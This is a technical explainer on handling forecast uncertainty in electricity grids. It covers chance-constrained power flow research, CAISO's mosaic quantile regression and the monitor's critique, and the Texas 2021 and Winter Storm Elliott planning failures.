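Several studies have found that wind forecast errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation*, Yi, Maldonado and Subramanyam (2025) added up simulated heavy-tailed errors from five wind units. The best-fitting normal distribution had a standard deviation of about 92, although more than 90% of the errors belonged to a group with a standard deviation of about 2. A margin based on the normal fit would be far too wide in almost every hour. The robust formula can't be used either, because it needs a finite variance and the distribution they simulated, the Cauchy, doesn't have one.

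Yi and colleagues use a mixture of several normal distributions, some narrow and some wide, which can approximate almost any shape and still leads to a cone program. Earlier researchers had fitted such mixtures to the errors of all wind farms at once. This becomes unreliable with many farms, because the number of quantities to estimate grows with the square of the number of farms. Yi and colleagues observed that only two numbers matter for any line: the total wind error, which determines how power stations respond, and the sum of the errors weighted by their effect on that line. They calculate these two numbers from the records, then fit the mixture to them.

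In tests on a 118-node network, the permitted risk was 5%. With simulated heavy-tailed errors, the most frequently violated limit was exceeded about 20% of the time under the older approach and slightly less than 10% under the new one, which is still almost twice the permitted risk.

It also beat the older approach on real data from the Nord Pool power exchange, but it violated limits more often than in the simulated case. The data came from Germany, Austria, France and Poland and covered only 15 days in February and March 2025. The researchers kept a fifth of the data, or 288 quarter-hours, for testing. In a sample that small, a limit with a true violation risk of 5% could easily be violated 7% of the time, and the researchers reported the worst result among all the limits. Chance may therefore explain part of the excess, but it cannot explain the simulated result, which came from ten runs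 of 2,000 test cases each.

The new approach had its clearest advantage on the Polish grid with 50 wind units, where it found a feasible schedule and the older approach found none in ten runs. Fitting a separate distribution for each line and then solving the problem took about nine minutes on a laptop, and the fitting can be done in parallel or in advance.

### The highest level a network can support

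All these methods need someone to choose the permitted risk. According to Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, this choice is usually based on engineering rules of thumb. Their method instead calculates the highest probability of staying within limits that a network can support. Suppose the city in the example needs at least 90 MW from the coast, and the standard deviation of the line's flow cannot go below 5 MW. The margin below the line's limit is then at most two standard deviations, so the highest achievable probability is 97.7%. If the operator required 99%, no schedule would be feasible.

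In a 14-node network, Wang and colleagues found that raising the required probability of staying within limits on one line lowered the highest probability achievable on another. In a 39-node network the relationship was less regular, and in some ranges lowering the requirement on one line did not raise the probability achievable on the other. An operator who requires the same probability for every line may therefore be giving up protection on the lines that matter most.

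The calculation cannot determine what level of risk is acceptable. It leaves out the cost of generation, so the highest reliability level it finds may be far too expensive, and on a weak network that level may still be too low. The calculation is most useful when operators need to find out that a target is out of reach before the dispatch fails.

### When the line limit is also a forecast

The discussion so far has treated the limit as a fixed number, but a line's true capacity depends on the weather. Wind and cold air cool the line, so it can carry more current before it overheats. Many operators use a static rating based on cautious weather assumptions, whereas a dynamic line rating follows actual conditions. *Unlocking Transmission Flexibility under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Graf and Dvorkin, 2025) cites capacity gains of up to 12% on average over a year at Oncor, a Texas network company, and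 up to 15% in winter on important routes in New York.

A dynamic rating for later in the day is itself a forecast, and it can be wrong at the same time as the wind forecast. The chance constraint then applies to the gap between two uncertain quantities. Suppose the flow and the rating each have a standard deviation of 5 MW. The margin for a 1% risk depends on how their errors are related:

- If the errors are independent, the margin is 16.4 MW.
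- If flow and rating tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5, it is 11.6 MW.
- If one tends to rise as the other falls, with a correlation of −0.5, it is 20.1 MW.

A line that carries power away from a wind farm may belong to the second group, because unexpected wind increases the flow but also cools the line. A line that brings in replacement power when the wind drops is more likely to belong to the third, because the calm that increases its flow also reduces its capacity. An operator who ignores this correlation between flow and capacity would hold too much margin on the wind farm's line and too little on the line bringing in replacement power.

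Zhou and colleagues include this correlation in their dispatch model. A line takes about 15 to 60 minutes to heat up, while American operators dispatch power stations every five minutes, so the model limits the line's temperature instead of its flow. A cool line can then briefly carry more than its steady rating if the operator lets it cool afterwards. They applied this method to models of the New York grid. They attribute the slow adoption of dynamic ratings partly to the cost of sensors and software, and partly to weak incentives, because network companies would pay for the equipment while most of the savings would go to generators and customers.

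### The European reliability margin

The closest legal equivalent to a chance constraint is the "reliability margin" on lines that affect trade between European countries. Operators calculate a day or more ahead how much trade these lines can carry, using a predicted flow for each line that will differ from the actual flow. Article 22 of Regulation (EU) 2015/1222, the EU's law on cross-border electricity capacity, requires operators to set aside a margin for this difference. They must first estimate the probability distribution of the deviations between expected and actual flows, then derive the margin from that distribution, following principles common to the region.

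The law does not specify a percentile. For the Core region, which covers much of the continent from France to Romania, ACER's 2019 method uses the 90th percentile of past deviations. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 MW, this would reserve 6.4 MW of the 100 MW line and leave 93.6 MW.

A 10% risk is less lax than it looks beside the 1% or 5% that researchers use, because the figures measure different things. The European calculation already allows for the sudden loss of another line or power station under the N-1 rule. When a flow exceeds the margin, the line would therefore usually be overloaded only if that failure occurred. Operators also have time after the market closes to change the output of power stations and relieve the line.

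The margin also differs from a full chance constraint in that it stays the same whichever power stations run, because operators calculate it from past records and subtract it before trading begins. With chance-constrained dispatch, operators can choose stations whose response reduces the uncertainty on a crowded line, as the coastal gas plant's did in the example. The European method gives up that saving, but it doesn't assume that errors are normally distributed, and anyone with the records can repeat the calculation.

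Operators also face pressure to keep the margin small. A later EU law, Regulation 2019/943, generally requires them to offer at least 70% of a line's secure capacity for trade between price zones. The reliability margin must fit within the remaining 30%, along with flows from trade inside each zone and flows that spill over from neighbours.

### What keeps the full method out of control rooms

Computing time is no longer the main obstacle, at least for the basic version of the method. More than a decade ago, Bienstock and colleagues solved their model of the Bonneville grid in under ten seconds and presented the method as a modest change to existing practice. But the studies from 2025 still test it on models.

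One reason is that the basic version covers only an intact grid. Under N-1, flows must also be acceptable after any single failure. For the 3,514 lines of the Polish model, that means about 12 million pairs of a failed line and a surviving one, each with its own margin. Operators can rule out most of these pairs quickly, but the problem is still far larger than the one that took 30 seconds. Voltage and stability limits also add equations that do not fit the linear model.

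The data are another difficulty, because a 1% risk depends on the tail of the error distribution, and the estimate of that tail has to be right for each line under the conditions of the day. The results of Yi and colleagues suggest that even a method designed for heavy tails can lead to twice the stated risk. An operator might reasonably prefer a cruder margin with known weaknesses to a precise figure that could be wrong.

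The method would also change how power stations earn money. A station's share of the response would vary with each dispatch, and it might have to produce less than its price alone would justify because it is well placed to steady a particular line. Zhou and colleagues derive energy and reserve prices that would make each generator willing to follow such a schedule, but their proof assumes a perfectly competitive market. Operators would need to build these prices into market rules and explain them to the companies that pay them.

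The benefit may be smaller in live dispatch than in the tests. Bienstock and colleagues considered a dispatch held for 15 minutes to an hour, and they assumed wind errors with a standard deviation of 30% of output. An operator who updates the dispatch every five minutes can correct many errors before a line overheats. Chance constraints are more useful in day-ahead scheduling, when forecast errors are larger and the operator can still choose which power stations will run.

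## Testing whether the stated probabilities hold

A reserve requirement or line margin gives the stated level of protection only if the forecast behind it is well calibrated. Operators can check this by comparing past forecasts with what happened. No single test is enough, because a forecast can pass one and still be of little use. For example, after California's grid operator, CAISO, changed its forecasting method in 2023, its own market monitor disputed that the new method was better.

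### Counting the misses

The simplest test compares coverage, the share of hours in which the forecast error stays within its bound, with the target. Suppose an operator forecasts an upper bound that errors should stay below 97.5% of the time. Over 400 hours, the error should exceed the bound in about ten. If it does so in 15, coverage is 96.25%, which is below target but could be due to chance.

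A binomial test gives the probability of seeing at least as many misses as were observed if the chance of a miss really were 2.5% in every hour. For 15 misses the probability is 8%, and for 16 it is just under 5%, a common threshold for rejecting a forecast. Too few misses suggest that the operator is buying more reserve than it intended. If the 2.5% chance were correct, three or fewer misses would occur only about 1% of the time.

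A faulty forecast can pass the test. One with twice the intended risk would average 20 misses in 400 hours, but about 15% of the time it would have 15 or fewer and pass.

The binomial test also assumes that each hour is independent of the last, which is rarely true of forecast errors. Jeong (2023), in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*, a study for CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring, found that errors 15 minutes apart had a correlation of 0.78, which fell to 0.4 after an hour and 0.08 after three hours.

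The number of misses varies more when they come in runs. A 30-day month has 2,880 quarter-hours, so a 97.5% bound should produce 72 misses on average. If misses are independent, the count typically varies by about 8, so 90 would be suspicious. But 90 would be unremarkable if misses always came in runs of four, because the count would then typically vary by about 17.

An operator can check for clustering by comparing the chance of a miss just after another miss with the overall chance. Some clustering is unavoidable when forecasts are made nearly an hour ahead, because the operator has already issued the next few bounds by the time it learns of the first miss. Misses that persist for longer, or that occur mostly in certain weather, suggest that the forecast leaves out useful information. Belgium's fixed reserve requirement had this fault, although its average coverage matched the target.

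### Scoring the size of the requirement

An operator can always raise coverage by holding more reserve, so it also has to look at the average size of the requirement. In September 2022, CAISO added as much as 10,000 MW to the demand forecast it used to decide, a day ahead, which extra plants to start. At its largest, the adjustment equaled almost a fifth of that month's record demand of 52,061 MW. Bautista Alderete and Hundiwale (2024), in *RUC adjustments and their market implications*, explain that CAISO had added the separate uncertainties together, as if the worst errors would all happen at once.

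The pinball loss combines coverage and size in one score. If *q* is the forecast bound, *y* the outcome and *τ* the intended probability of staying below the bound, the loss is:

- *τ* × (*y* − *q*) if the outcome is above the bound
- (1 − *τ*) × (*q* − *y*) if it is below

For a 97.5% bound, each megawatt of shortfall adds 0.975 to the score and each unused megawatt adds 0.025, so a lower average score is better. With a bound of 1,000 MW, an outcome of 200 MW leaves 800 MW unused and scores 20, while an outcome of 1,400 MW leaves a shortfall of 400 MW and scores 390.

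With these weights, raising the bound by one megawatt adds 0.025 to the loss when the outcome is below the bound and subtracts 0.975 when it is above. The two effects balance when outcomes exceed the bound 2.5% of the time, so a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by overstating or understating the risk. The score can only be used to compare forecasts over the same period, because volatile weather raises the loss of even the best forecast.

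### California's new method

CAISO forecasts net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. It runs one market every 15 minutes and another every five, and the net load forecast can change between the two. To cover the difference, CAISO buys "flexible ramping" capacity from plants that can raise or lower their output quickly. It aims for the upward and downward requirements to each cover 97.5% of errors, so that 95% fall between them.

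The same calculation feeds a test in the Western Energy Imbalance Market, where grid operators across the western United States trade power in real time. Before each hour, every area must show that it has enough capacity and flexibility of its own. An area that fails the test generally cannot increase its imports through the market.

Until February 2023, CAISO set its requirements at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a histogram of forecast errors from the same hour on the previous 40 weekdays or 20 weekend days. This method ignored the current forecast, so a large wind error on a stormy day could set the requirement for a calm day.

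The replacement, "mosaic" quantile regression, was meant to correct this. Ordinary regression estimates how the average of one quantity varies with another, while quantile regression does the same for a chosen percentile. CAISO's version has two stages:

1. For demand, solar and wind separately, it fits a curve of the form *aX*² + *bX* + *c*, where *X* is the forecast and the result is an extreme percentile of the error.
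2. It combines the three results with the old histogram percentiles into a single "mosaic variable", then fits a second curve that relates this variable to the extreme percentile of the net load error.

CAISO then enters the current forecasts into the fitted curves to obtain the requirement. It originally used data from the previous 180 days and fitted separate curves for each area and hour, and for weekdays and weekends.

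### What the market monitor found

Jeong replicated the method and compared it with a histogram that used the same 180 days. The results below are for upward requirements in the 15-minute market from February to September 2023, for the group of areas that had passed the hourly test. The evening figures cover 4 p.m. to 9 p.m.

| | Histogram, all hours | Mosaic, all hours | Histogram, evening | Mosaic, evening |
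|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 97% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Average requirement (MW) | 1,510 | 1,367 | 1,801 | 1,765 |
| Average size of a miss (MW) | 310 | 320 | 375 | 424 |
| Approximate pinball loss | 45 | 46 | 55 | 60 |

Jeong concluded that neither method was clearly better, because the histogram covered slightly more errors and the mosaic method required less capacity. The review did not use the pinball loss, but its averages are enough to estimate it. Rounding in the coverage figures could change each estimate by up to 2, so the methods tie over the whole day. In the evening, when California's solar output falls, the histogram was better.

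The mosaic method also missed its target. Its bound covered 96% of errors, so about 4% exceeded it instead of 2.5%. That is roughly 930 quarter-hours over the eight months instead of 580, a gap too large to be due to chance, even if misses came in runs of four.

The new method did no better partly because there were few extreme observations. Each weekday regression used about 514 quarter-hours, of which only about 13 lay beyond the 97.5th percentile. Each weekend regression used about 205, with about five beyond that percentile. Neighbouring quarter-hours tend to have similar errors, so even those 13 may come from only a few days.

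Jeong then repeatedly resampled the data and refitted the curves to test whether their coefficients, *a* and *b*, were distinguishable from zero. Only about 35% of the coefficients were. The share was highest for solar, particularly around sunrise and sunset, whose timing shifts over a 180-day sample. In the final stage, which sets the requirement, the share was about 20% for upward errors and 27% for downward ones.

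These percentages probably understate the method's value. Because *X* and *X*² rise together, neither coefficient may be significant on its own even when the relationship is real, and Jeong notes that a small sample could also produce such results. A more telling experiment replaced the mosaic variable with random numbers. For most hours, the resulting average requirements were close to those of both the mosaic method and the histogram. The main exception was between about 7 a.m. and 11 a.m., when the mosaic requirements differed by around 500 MW, although coverage was lower.

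The regressions also produced some absurd results. Before CAISO applied its caps, the calculated requirements ranged from −870,000 MW to 400,000 MW, and about 0.8% of them exceeded 10,000 MW in magnitude.

Jeong pointed out that the histogram percentiles CAISO added to the mosaic variable were a design error, since they were constant within each sample and had no effect on the forecast. Jeong also objected that the 15-minute forecast appears on both sides of the first-stage regressions, as a predictor and as part of the error being predicted. This objection is less convincing, because subtracting a known number from the outcome lowers the fitted percentile by the same amount, and the regression still describes how the error varies with the forecast.

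The monitor recommended that CAISO consider returning to the histogram while it developed something better. It wanted a separate model for each use of the forecasts. For the hourly test, it wanted a much simpler rule based on each area's demand, wind and solar, which would let areas work out in advance what they would have to show. If CAISO kept the mosaic method, the monitor wanted it to correct the errors and use a longer sample with seasonal adjustments.

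### CAISO's response

CAISO kept the method. In *Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis*, Motley (2024) told CAISO's governing bodies that the mosaic requirements were lower on average and captured errors better at critical times. Motley acknowledged that coverage was slightly below the 95% target and that the method performed worse on weekends because a 180-day sample contained only about 51 weekend days.

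CAISO made two corrections that year. From 3 April it stopped separating weekdays from weekends, as it announced in *Changes to Net-Demand Uncertainty Requirement Calculation Methodology in Flexible Ramping Product* (2024). From 14 August, under a second notice with the same title, it changed the 180-day sample to consist of the last 90 days and the 90 days that followed the same date a year earlier. In October, for example, the sample now includes the summer just past and the previous autumn.

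The two sides also disagreed about how to judge a forecast. *Evaluating Uncertainty Requirement Performance* (Motley, 2024) argued that no single observable measure was enough and proposed a weighted combination called Hscore. According to CAISO, the mosaic method consistently beat the histogram. However, Hscore's weights are a matter of choice, and different weights can change which method wins. The pinball loss avoids this problem because its weights follow from the percentile CAISO has already chosen.

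As a member of CAISO's Market Surveillance Committee, Harvey (2024) raised a more basic requirement in *Mosaic Metrics Discussion*: the benefits of a forecast used to start extra plants must exceed its costs. Performing better than another forecast does not show that it meets this requirement.

### Coverage in 2025

The monitor's opinion had not changed by the end of 2025. *Western Energy Imbalance Market Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Metrics Report covering Q3 2025* (Narasimhan, 2025) found that mosaic requirements were often similar to histogram requirements. The mosaic requirements were somewhat lower on average but varied more and sometimes fell to zero.

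Coverage in the hourly test was much lower at the end of the hour than at the beginning. CAISO calculates the requirement from errors that develop over 45 to 55 minutes, but the forecasts used in the test are up to about 100 minutes old by the last quarter-hour. If errors over this longer period were normally distributed with a 25% larger standard deviation, a range meant to cover 95% of them would cover 88%. A better regression cannot correct this unless CAISO also measures errors over this longer period.

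The choice of percentile matters more in this test than in the flexible ramping market because an area must meet the whole requirement to pass, whereas CAISO can buy less flexible ramping capacity when the cost exceeds the expected benefit. The monitor has asked CAISO to consider whether 95% is the right level. Failures were rare that quarter, with every area failing each type of test in less than 1% of intervals.

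### Extending the method to the day ahead

CAISO has since applied the mosaic method to imbalance reserves, which cover changes in net load between the day-ahead market and the 15-minute market. In Jeong's California data, upward errors between these two markets had a standard deviation of 1,330 MW, compared with 509 MW between the 15-minute and five-minute markets.

*Imbalance Reserves (IR) Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary* (Steckel, 2025) describes CAISO's simulation of two years of requirements for seven areas. In the first results, the forecasts in about half of the data were matched to the wrong hour. Correcting this lowered the requirements and brought coverage closer to the 97.5% target, although some areas remained below it. Jeong had found a similar problem in the data CAISO used to choose the mosaic method, where the errors came from the wrong forecast interval.

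Steckel therefore recommended screening the data with an algorithm that flags unusual observations for a forecaster to review. In one sample year, the algorithm flagged a known computer fault on 22 June but did not flag the day before, which had monsoon weather and no such fault. This matters because a filter that discards real extremes makes the forecast look safer than it is.

Imbalance reserves took effect on 1 May 2026, when California and the two areas run by the utility PacifiCorp began sharing a day-ahead market, according to CAISO's *Monthly extended day-ahead market (EDAM) May performance report* (2026). Hildebrandt's *Department of Market Monitoring update* (2026) reports that California accounted for about 70% of the total reserve requirement from May to July. CAISO's *Monthly EDAM Performance Report* (2026) puts the cost of its upward reserves at about $1.7 million a month in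 May and June.

CAISO's *Recreating Mosaic Requirement for Imbalance Reserves* (2025) explains how companies can check the arithmetic by reproducing a requirement from published forecasts and coefficients. This partly answers the monitor's complaint that the method was hard to follow, but reproducing a requirement does not test whether it covers the intended share of errors.

### Repairs and what they cost

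Doubling the sample from 180 days to 360 would give a weekday regression about 26 observations beyond the 97.5th percentile instead of 13, but the older data would come from a time when the grid had fewer solar farms and batteries. Jeong wanted more than 180 days for flexible ramping, while Steckel recommended 150 days for imbalance reserves.

Pooling gives more data without going further back in time. Merging weekdays and weekends more than tripled the number of days available for weekend forecasts, but it ignored real differences in demand. The monitor has also considered pooling different hours. But in Jeong's data, errors in the 15-minute market had much heavier tails before 7 a.m. than later in the day, so a shared bound could be too low in the early morning and too high in the afternoon.

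In summer, forecast demand could be far above anything in the previous 180 days, and the fitted curve then produced extreme requirements. Seasonal controls reduce this risk by including data from the same season of the previous year, but half of the sample is then nine months to a year old.

Caps and floors limit the damage from a bad calculation. CAISO caps requirements at levels based on the 99th percentile of past errors and sets a floor of 0.1 MW. Narasimhan found that the caps applied to about 7% of upward requirements and 9% of downward ones in the third quarter of 2025. In most of these cases the cap was a histogram percentile for that hour, so CAISO was in effect using a version of its old method. A cap can also remove protection when conditions are worse than any in the sample. Steckel tested a lower cap, at the 98.5th percentile, and found that coverage in several areas fell further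 below target.

Operators can also raise the percentile when they expect trouble. *Adapting probabilistic forecasts based on conditions* (Matsunobu, 2024) describes how CAISO does this when it decides the day before whether to start extra plants. CAISO aimed for the 97.5th percentile during a cold spell across the West and the 75th in the days that followed. This saves money on ordinary days but relies on forecasters to recognise the dangerous ones. It also makes testing harder, because each percentile needs its own record. Ten extreme days a year contain 240 hours, in which a 97.5% bound should produce only six misses, and those might all occur in one storm.

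### Standards too rare to test

All these tests depend on having enough misses to count. Ten expected misses are roughly enough to detect a doubling of the risk. A grid that meets its standard would have 16 or more about 5% of the time, while one with twice the risk would do so about 84% of the time. The wait for ten expected misses depends on the standard:

| Standard | Expected misses a year | Time to reach ten |
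|---|---|---|
| 97.5% of quarter-hours (each direction in California) | 876 | 4 days |
| 99% of quarter-hours (EU minimum for restoration reserve) | 350 | 10 days |
| 99.9% of quarter-hours (Belgium) | 35 | 3½ months |
| One event in ten years (North American planning) | 0.1 | 100 years |
| One event in 20 years (European containment reserve) | 0.05 | 200 years |

These times assume independent misses, so clustering would make them longer.

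A decade without a shortfall is weak evidence that a grid meets the one-in-ten standard. If shortfalls occur independently at an average rate of one per decade, the probability of having none in ten years is *e*⁻¹, or 37%. At twice that rate, the probability is still 14% (*e*⁻²). For someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely, a decade without a shortfall would raise the probability that the grid meets the standard from 50% to only 73%.

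A bad decade is not conclusive either, because a grid that exactly meets the standard has a 26% chance of two or more events in ten years. A century of records would give a clearer answer, but by then the power stations, the demand and possibly the climate would be different.

Planners can combine records from several regions, but neighbouring regions share the same storms, so their records are not independent evidence. Planners can also test the parts of the model for which data are plentiful, such as power station failure rates and demand forecast errors. Good results on ordinary days do not show how those parts behave together in extreme weather, when many plants may fail at once and demand may reach a record high.

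## When the forecast missed the worst case

Before each season, American grid operators publish assessments that compare forecast demand with available generating capacity, often including an "extreme" case for bad weather. In California in 2020, Texas in 2021 and the eastern United States in 2022, conditions were worse than planners had allowed for, and operators had to shed load. In each emergency, the same weather raised demand and disabled power stations, although planners had largely treated these as separate risks.

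### California, August 2020

California's electricity suppliers had to secure enough capacity for the peak demand of a one-in-two-year summer plus 15%, according to Greentech Media. That peak is the 50% quantile, so demand should exceed it in half of all years. The extra 15% had to cover operating reserve, breakdowns and hotter weather. In mid-August 2020, temperatures across much of the West were 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit above normal, and the president of the state's utilities commission called the heat a once-in-35-years event.

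The heat also forced 1,400 to 2,000 MW of gas-fired plant out of service, according to Energy-Storage.news' *California power outage report says generation-plus-storage crucial to prevent it happening again*. Another 400 MW was already closed for planned work. California needed more imports, but neighbouring states were hot too. CAISO ordered rotating power cuts that affected about 492,000 customers on 14 August and 321,000 on 15 August, according to the official inquiry. The largest shortfall was just over 1,000 MW.

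The operator and two state energy agencies investigated. Their *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (CAISO, CPUC and CEC, 2020) concluded that demand had exceeded planning targets that were never designed for such heat and gave too little protection in the early evening. On 14 August demand peaked at 4:56 p.m., but demand minus wind and solar output peaked at 6:51 p.m. Trading practices made the shortage worse, because some companies scheduled too little demand the day before and purely financial trades hid how tight supply was. The final analysis, which CPUC (2021) announced in January, confirmed these explanations.

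Planners wrongly assumed that a single margin above an ordinary summer peak would cover extreme heat, breakdowns and the loss of solar power after the peak.

### Texas, February 2021

Texas appeared to have plenty of spare generating capacity before the winter of 2020–21. NERC's winter assessment gave it a reserve margin of 49.8%, against a reference level of 13.8%. ERCOT expected demand to peak at 57,699 MW in normal weather. Its most extreme scenario assumed demand of 67,208 MW, which had a 10% chance of being exceeded, and outages of 13,953 MW, the 95th percentile of the expected range. That would still have left 1,352 MW in reserve.

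FERC and NERC estimate that demand would have reached 76,819 MW on 15 February if ERCOT had not cut it, about 9,600 MW above ERCOT's extreme case. An average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable for more than two days, about 20,000 MW more than in the extreme case, although ERCOT and the inquiry by FERC and NERC may have counted outages slightly differently.

ERCOT had based its figure for typical outages on the previous three winters, which excluded the severe freeze of February 2011. It had a separate case for low wind but did not combine it with extreme demand and extreme outages. Combining all three would have shown a deficit of 3,927 MW, enough to give a warning but only a fifth of the load that ERCOT eventually shed.

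Across Texas and neighbouring states, freezing caused 44% of the plant failures and fuel problems caused 31%. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half its January average. Mechanical and electrical faults caused another 21% of failures and became more common as temperatures fell. In 81% of the failures caused by freezing, the temperature was above the minimum the unit was supposed to withstand, so both the operators' weather assumptions and their information about their plants were wrong.

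### The eastern United States, December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott reached the eastern grid just before Christmas 2022. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) found that more than 127,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable at the worst point, or 18% of what planners had expected. This was 32,500 MW more than in NERC's worst case, which already combined low plant output, low wind and gas supply problems. Operators in the Southeast shed more than 5,400 MW of load in total, a record for the eastern grid.

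The table compares Texas with two areas hit by Elliott, PJM and the region served by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility:

| | Texas, February 2021 | TVA, December 2022 | PJM, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand in the extreme case (MW) | 67,208 | 34,363 | 143,782 |
| Peak demand in the event (MW) | 76,819 (estimated, without cuts) | 33,425 | 134,765 |
| Plant losses in the extreme case (MW) | 13,953 | 2,800 | 28,800 |
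| Plant losses in the event (MW) | About 34,000 | More than 6,000 | Nearly 46,000 |
| Largest amount of load shed (MW) | 20,000 | More than 3,000 | None |

PJM's 28,800 MW consists of 16,500 MW for outages, 6,200 MW for a single failure affecting gas supply and 6,100 MW for a complete lack of wind and sun. The figure for its actual outages comes from the consultancy ScottMadden, and the figure for its peak demand comes from S&P Global. S&P Global also reported that PJM sought up to $2 billion in penalties from plants that failed to deliver.

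The seasonal demand forecasts were high enough in December 2022. TVA set a winter record, but demand stayed below its extreme case. PJM's peak was below even its normal-weather forecast of 136,867 MW. Both areas ran into trouble because they lost far more generating capacity than they had assumed. PJM avoided load shedding partly because demand was about 9,000 MW below its extreme case. If demand had reached the extreme case, the same losses would have used up PJM's reserve and the 7,600 MW of demand it could cut through load management.

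Short-term demand forecasts were less accurate. PJM's first forecast for 23 December, made several days earlier, was 14% too low, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'*. Operators use such forecasts to decide which slow-starting plants to have ready.

They also depended on neighbours that were short of power themselves. LG&E/KU, which serves much of Kentucky, had assumed in its extreme case that 3.66% of coal capacity and 6.36% of gas capacity would break down. On 23 December, low pressure on one pipeline reduced its available capacity by about 900 MW, equivalent to 12% of the capacity it had projected. It imported 400 MW from PJM until PJM needed the power, and then 400 MW from TVA until TVA needed it. LG&E/KU then cut off more than 300 MW of demand, the first time it had done so because of a shortage of power.

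In the 2021 storm, MISO was able to import nearly 13,000 MW because the cold had not reached the grids to its east. Winter Storm Elliott was about 2,000 miles wide, so areas that normally supply each other ran short of power at the same time.

### Why independent breakdowns are the wrong model

Adequacy studies have traditionally assigned each plant an average outage rate and assumed that plants break down independently. On a large grid, this assumption implies that total losses will stay close to their average. PJM has about 1,400 generating units totaling about 183,000 MW. If they were all the same size and each was independently unavailable 7% of the time, losses would average about 12,800 MW, with a standard deviation of about 1,250 MW. The actual loss of 46,000 MW would be more than 25 standard deviations above that average. Real units vary in size, which widens the spread, but not nearly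 enough to explain a loss that large.

During Winter Storm Elliott, generation losses from several causes rose at the same time. In about 30 hours, PJM's losses from fuel problems rose from 576 MW to 13,283 MW, and those from freezing rose from 1,966 MW to 12,979 MW. Losses from mechanical and electrical faults almost tripled to 16,909 MW. More than 150 units meant for restarting the grid after a blackout, totalling 19,000 MW, also had outages during the storm.

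Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had already found evidence of this pattern in 2019, using 23 years of records for 1,845 generators in PJM's area. Gas and diesel units were more likely to fail in cold weather, and nuclear units in hot weather.

Assuming independence can also make an extreme case appear rarer than it is. ERCOT combined a demand level that had a 10% chance of being exceeded with an outage level that had a 5% chance. Both would be exceeded in one winter in 200 if demand and outages were independent at the time of peak demand, but this could happen in one winter in 20 if severe cold always caused both.

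Shortfalls can become much more likely when a single cause can stop many units at once. The town described earlier has five 100 MW units, each out of service 5% of the time, and a daily peak of 200 MW that lasts one hour. If the units break down independently, the town has about 0.01 shortfall days a year. A 0.1% chance each day that cold or a loss of fuel stops all five units adds 0.001 × 365, or about 0.37, shortfall days a year. That is more than 30 times the original figure and well above the limit of 0.1. Expected unserved energy rises from about 1 MWh a year to 74 MWh.

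Adding more units of the same kind would hardly help. If the shared failure stopped all of them, the town would still have about 0.37 shortfall days a year with 10 or 20 units. To meet the limit with its five units, the town would have to make the shared failure about three-quarters less likely, perhaps by insulating equipment or storing fuel on site.

Operators might not see the problem in outage records. The shared failure raises each unit's average outage rate from 5% to only about 5.1%. Three years of records would also have a one-in-three chance of containing no day with a shared failure, and a higher chance if the failures clustered in cold spells.

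### Changing how much each plant counts

Planners can represent shared causes by making outage rates depend on temperature, or by drawing weather and plant failures from the same historical days. A simulated cold spell then raises demand and disables plants at the same time. The results also affect a plant's capacity credit, the megawatts of reliable supply that planners count it as providing.

PJM used to base a conventional plant's credit on its average outage rate, so a 100 MW gas turbine that was unavailable 5% of the time counted as 95 MW. In their 2021 inquiry, FERC and NERC suggested considering whether the credit should reflect a gas plant's fuel contracts and the risk that several plants on the same pipeline would fail together. In January 2024, FERC approved a new method for PJM that measures how much each type of plant would help in the hours when the simulated grid runs short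 of power.

To calculate the capacity credit for a type of resource, PJM divides the unserved energy that one more megawatt of that type would prevent by the amount a perfectly reliable megawatt would prevent. In the town with the shared failure, a perfectly reliable sixth unit of 100 MW would prevent about 38 MWh a year. A sixth ordinary unit would prevent only about 1 MWh, because it would stop with the others on the worst days. Its capacity credit would therefore be about 3%, even though it works 95% of the time.

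Real gas plants do not all fail together, so the effect is less drastic. In the first auction under the new method, held in July 2024, PJM gave gas turbines a credit of 62% if they had no second fuel and 79% if they did. The difference rewards owners who can keep running when gas is scarce. Coal plants received 84% and nuclear plants 95%. The lower credits also reduced the capacity on offer, which, along with rising demand and plant closures, contributed to a ninefold increase in the auction price.

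The new credits address the right problem, but PJM has to estimate them from a few severe cold spells. A type of plant that performed badly during Elliott may keep a low credit even after its owners have improved their equipment. But if PJM raises the credit and the improvements have not worked, it will again count on power that those plants cannot deliver in severe cold.

### Making winter preparation compulsory

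After the 2011 freeze, FERC and NERC staff recommended winter protection for generators, but the owners resisted, questioning how they would recover the cost. Texas required winter plans but set no minimum standard for them, and 26 units in ERCOT's area still had no plan in 2021. About 82% of the companies that declared themselves ready for that winter had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing.

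NERC's first mandatory requirements for cold weather plans took effect in April 2023, after Winter Storm Elliott. More than 90% of the generators that failed in the storm already had a plan, yet over 75% of the freezing failures occurred at temperatures above the units' documented operating minimums. FERC said when it released the inquiry's final report that NERC needed to complete the stricter standards first proposed after the 2021 storm.

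The later standard, EOP-012, requires generator owners to prepare their plants for a low temperature calculated for each location, with exceptions where the work is not feasible. Only 0.2% of the location's hourly temperatures in December, January and February since 2000 were colder. Those months contain about 2,160 hours, so temperatures would fall below the limit for an average of about four hours each winter. Many of those hours would come in a few severe storms, when the plants are needed most.

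Inspectors can check equipment against a specified temperature far more easily than against a general duty to prepare. But a record that starts in 2000 leaves out the 1980s, which contained the five riskiest days in the 40-year Texas study described earlier. The standard applies to power stations, but the gas wells and processing plants that supply them are outside NERC's authority, so owners could protect every power station in a region and still run out of fuel.

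### Longer records and deliberate stress tests

Longer weather records help only if planners apply them to supply as well as demand. TVA estimated winter demand from temperatures going back to 1960, and its extreme forecast was high enough to cover demand during Elliott. But it allowed for only 2,800 MW of unplanned outages, less than half of what it lost. LG&E/KU similarly based its demand scenarios on weather since 1973 but assumed ordinary breakdown rates.

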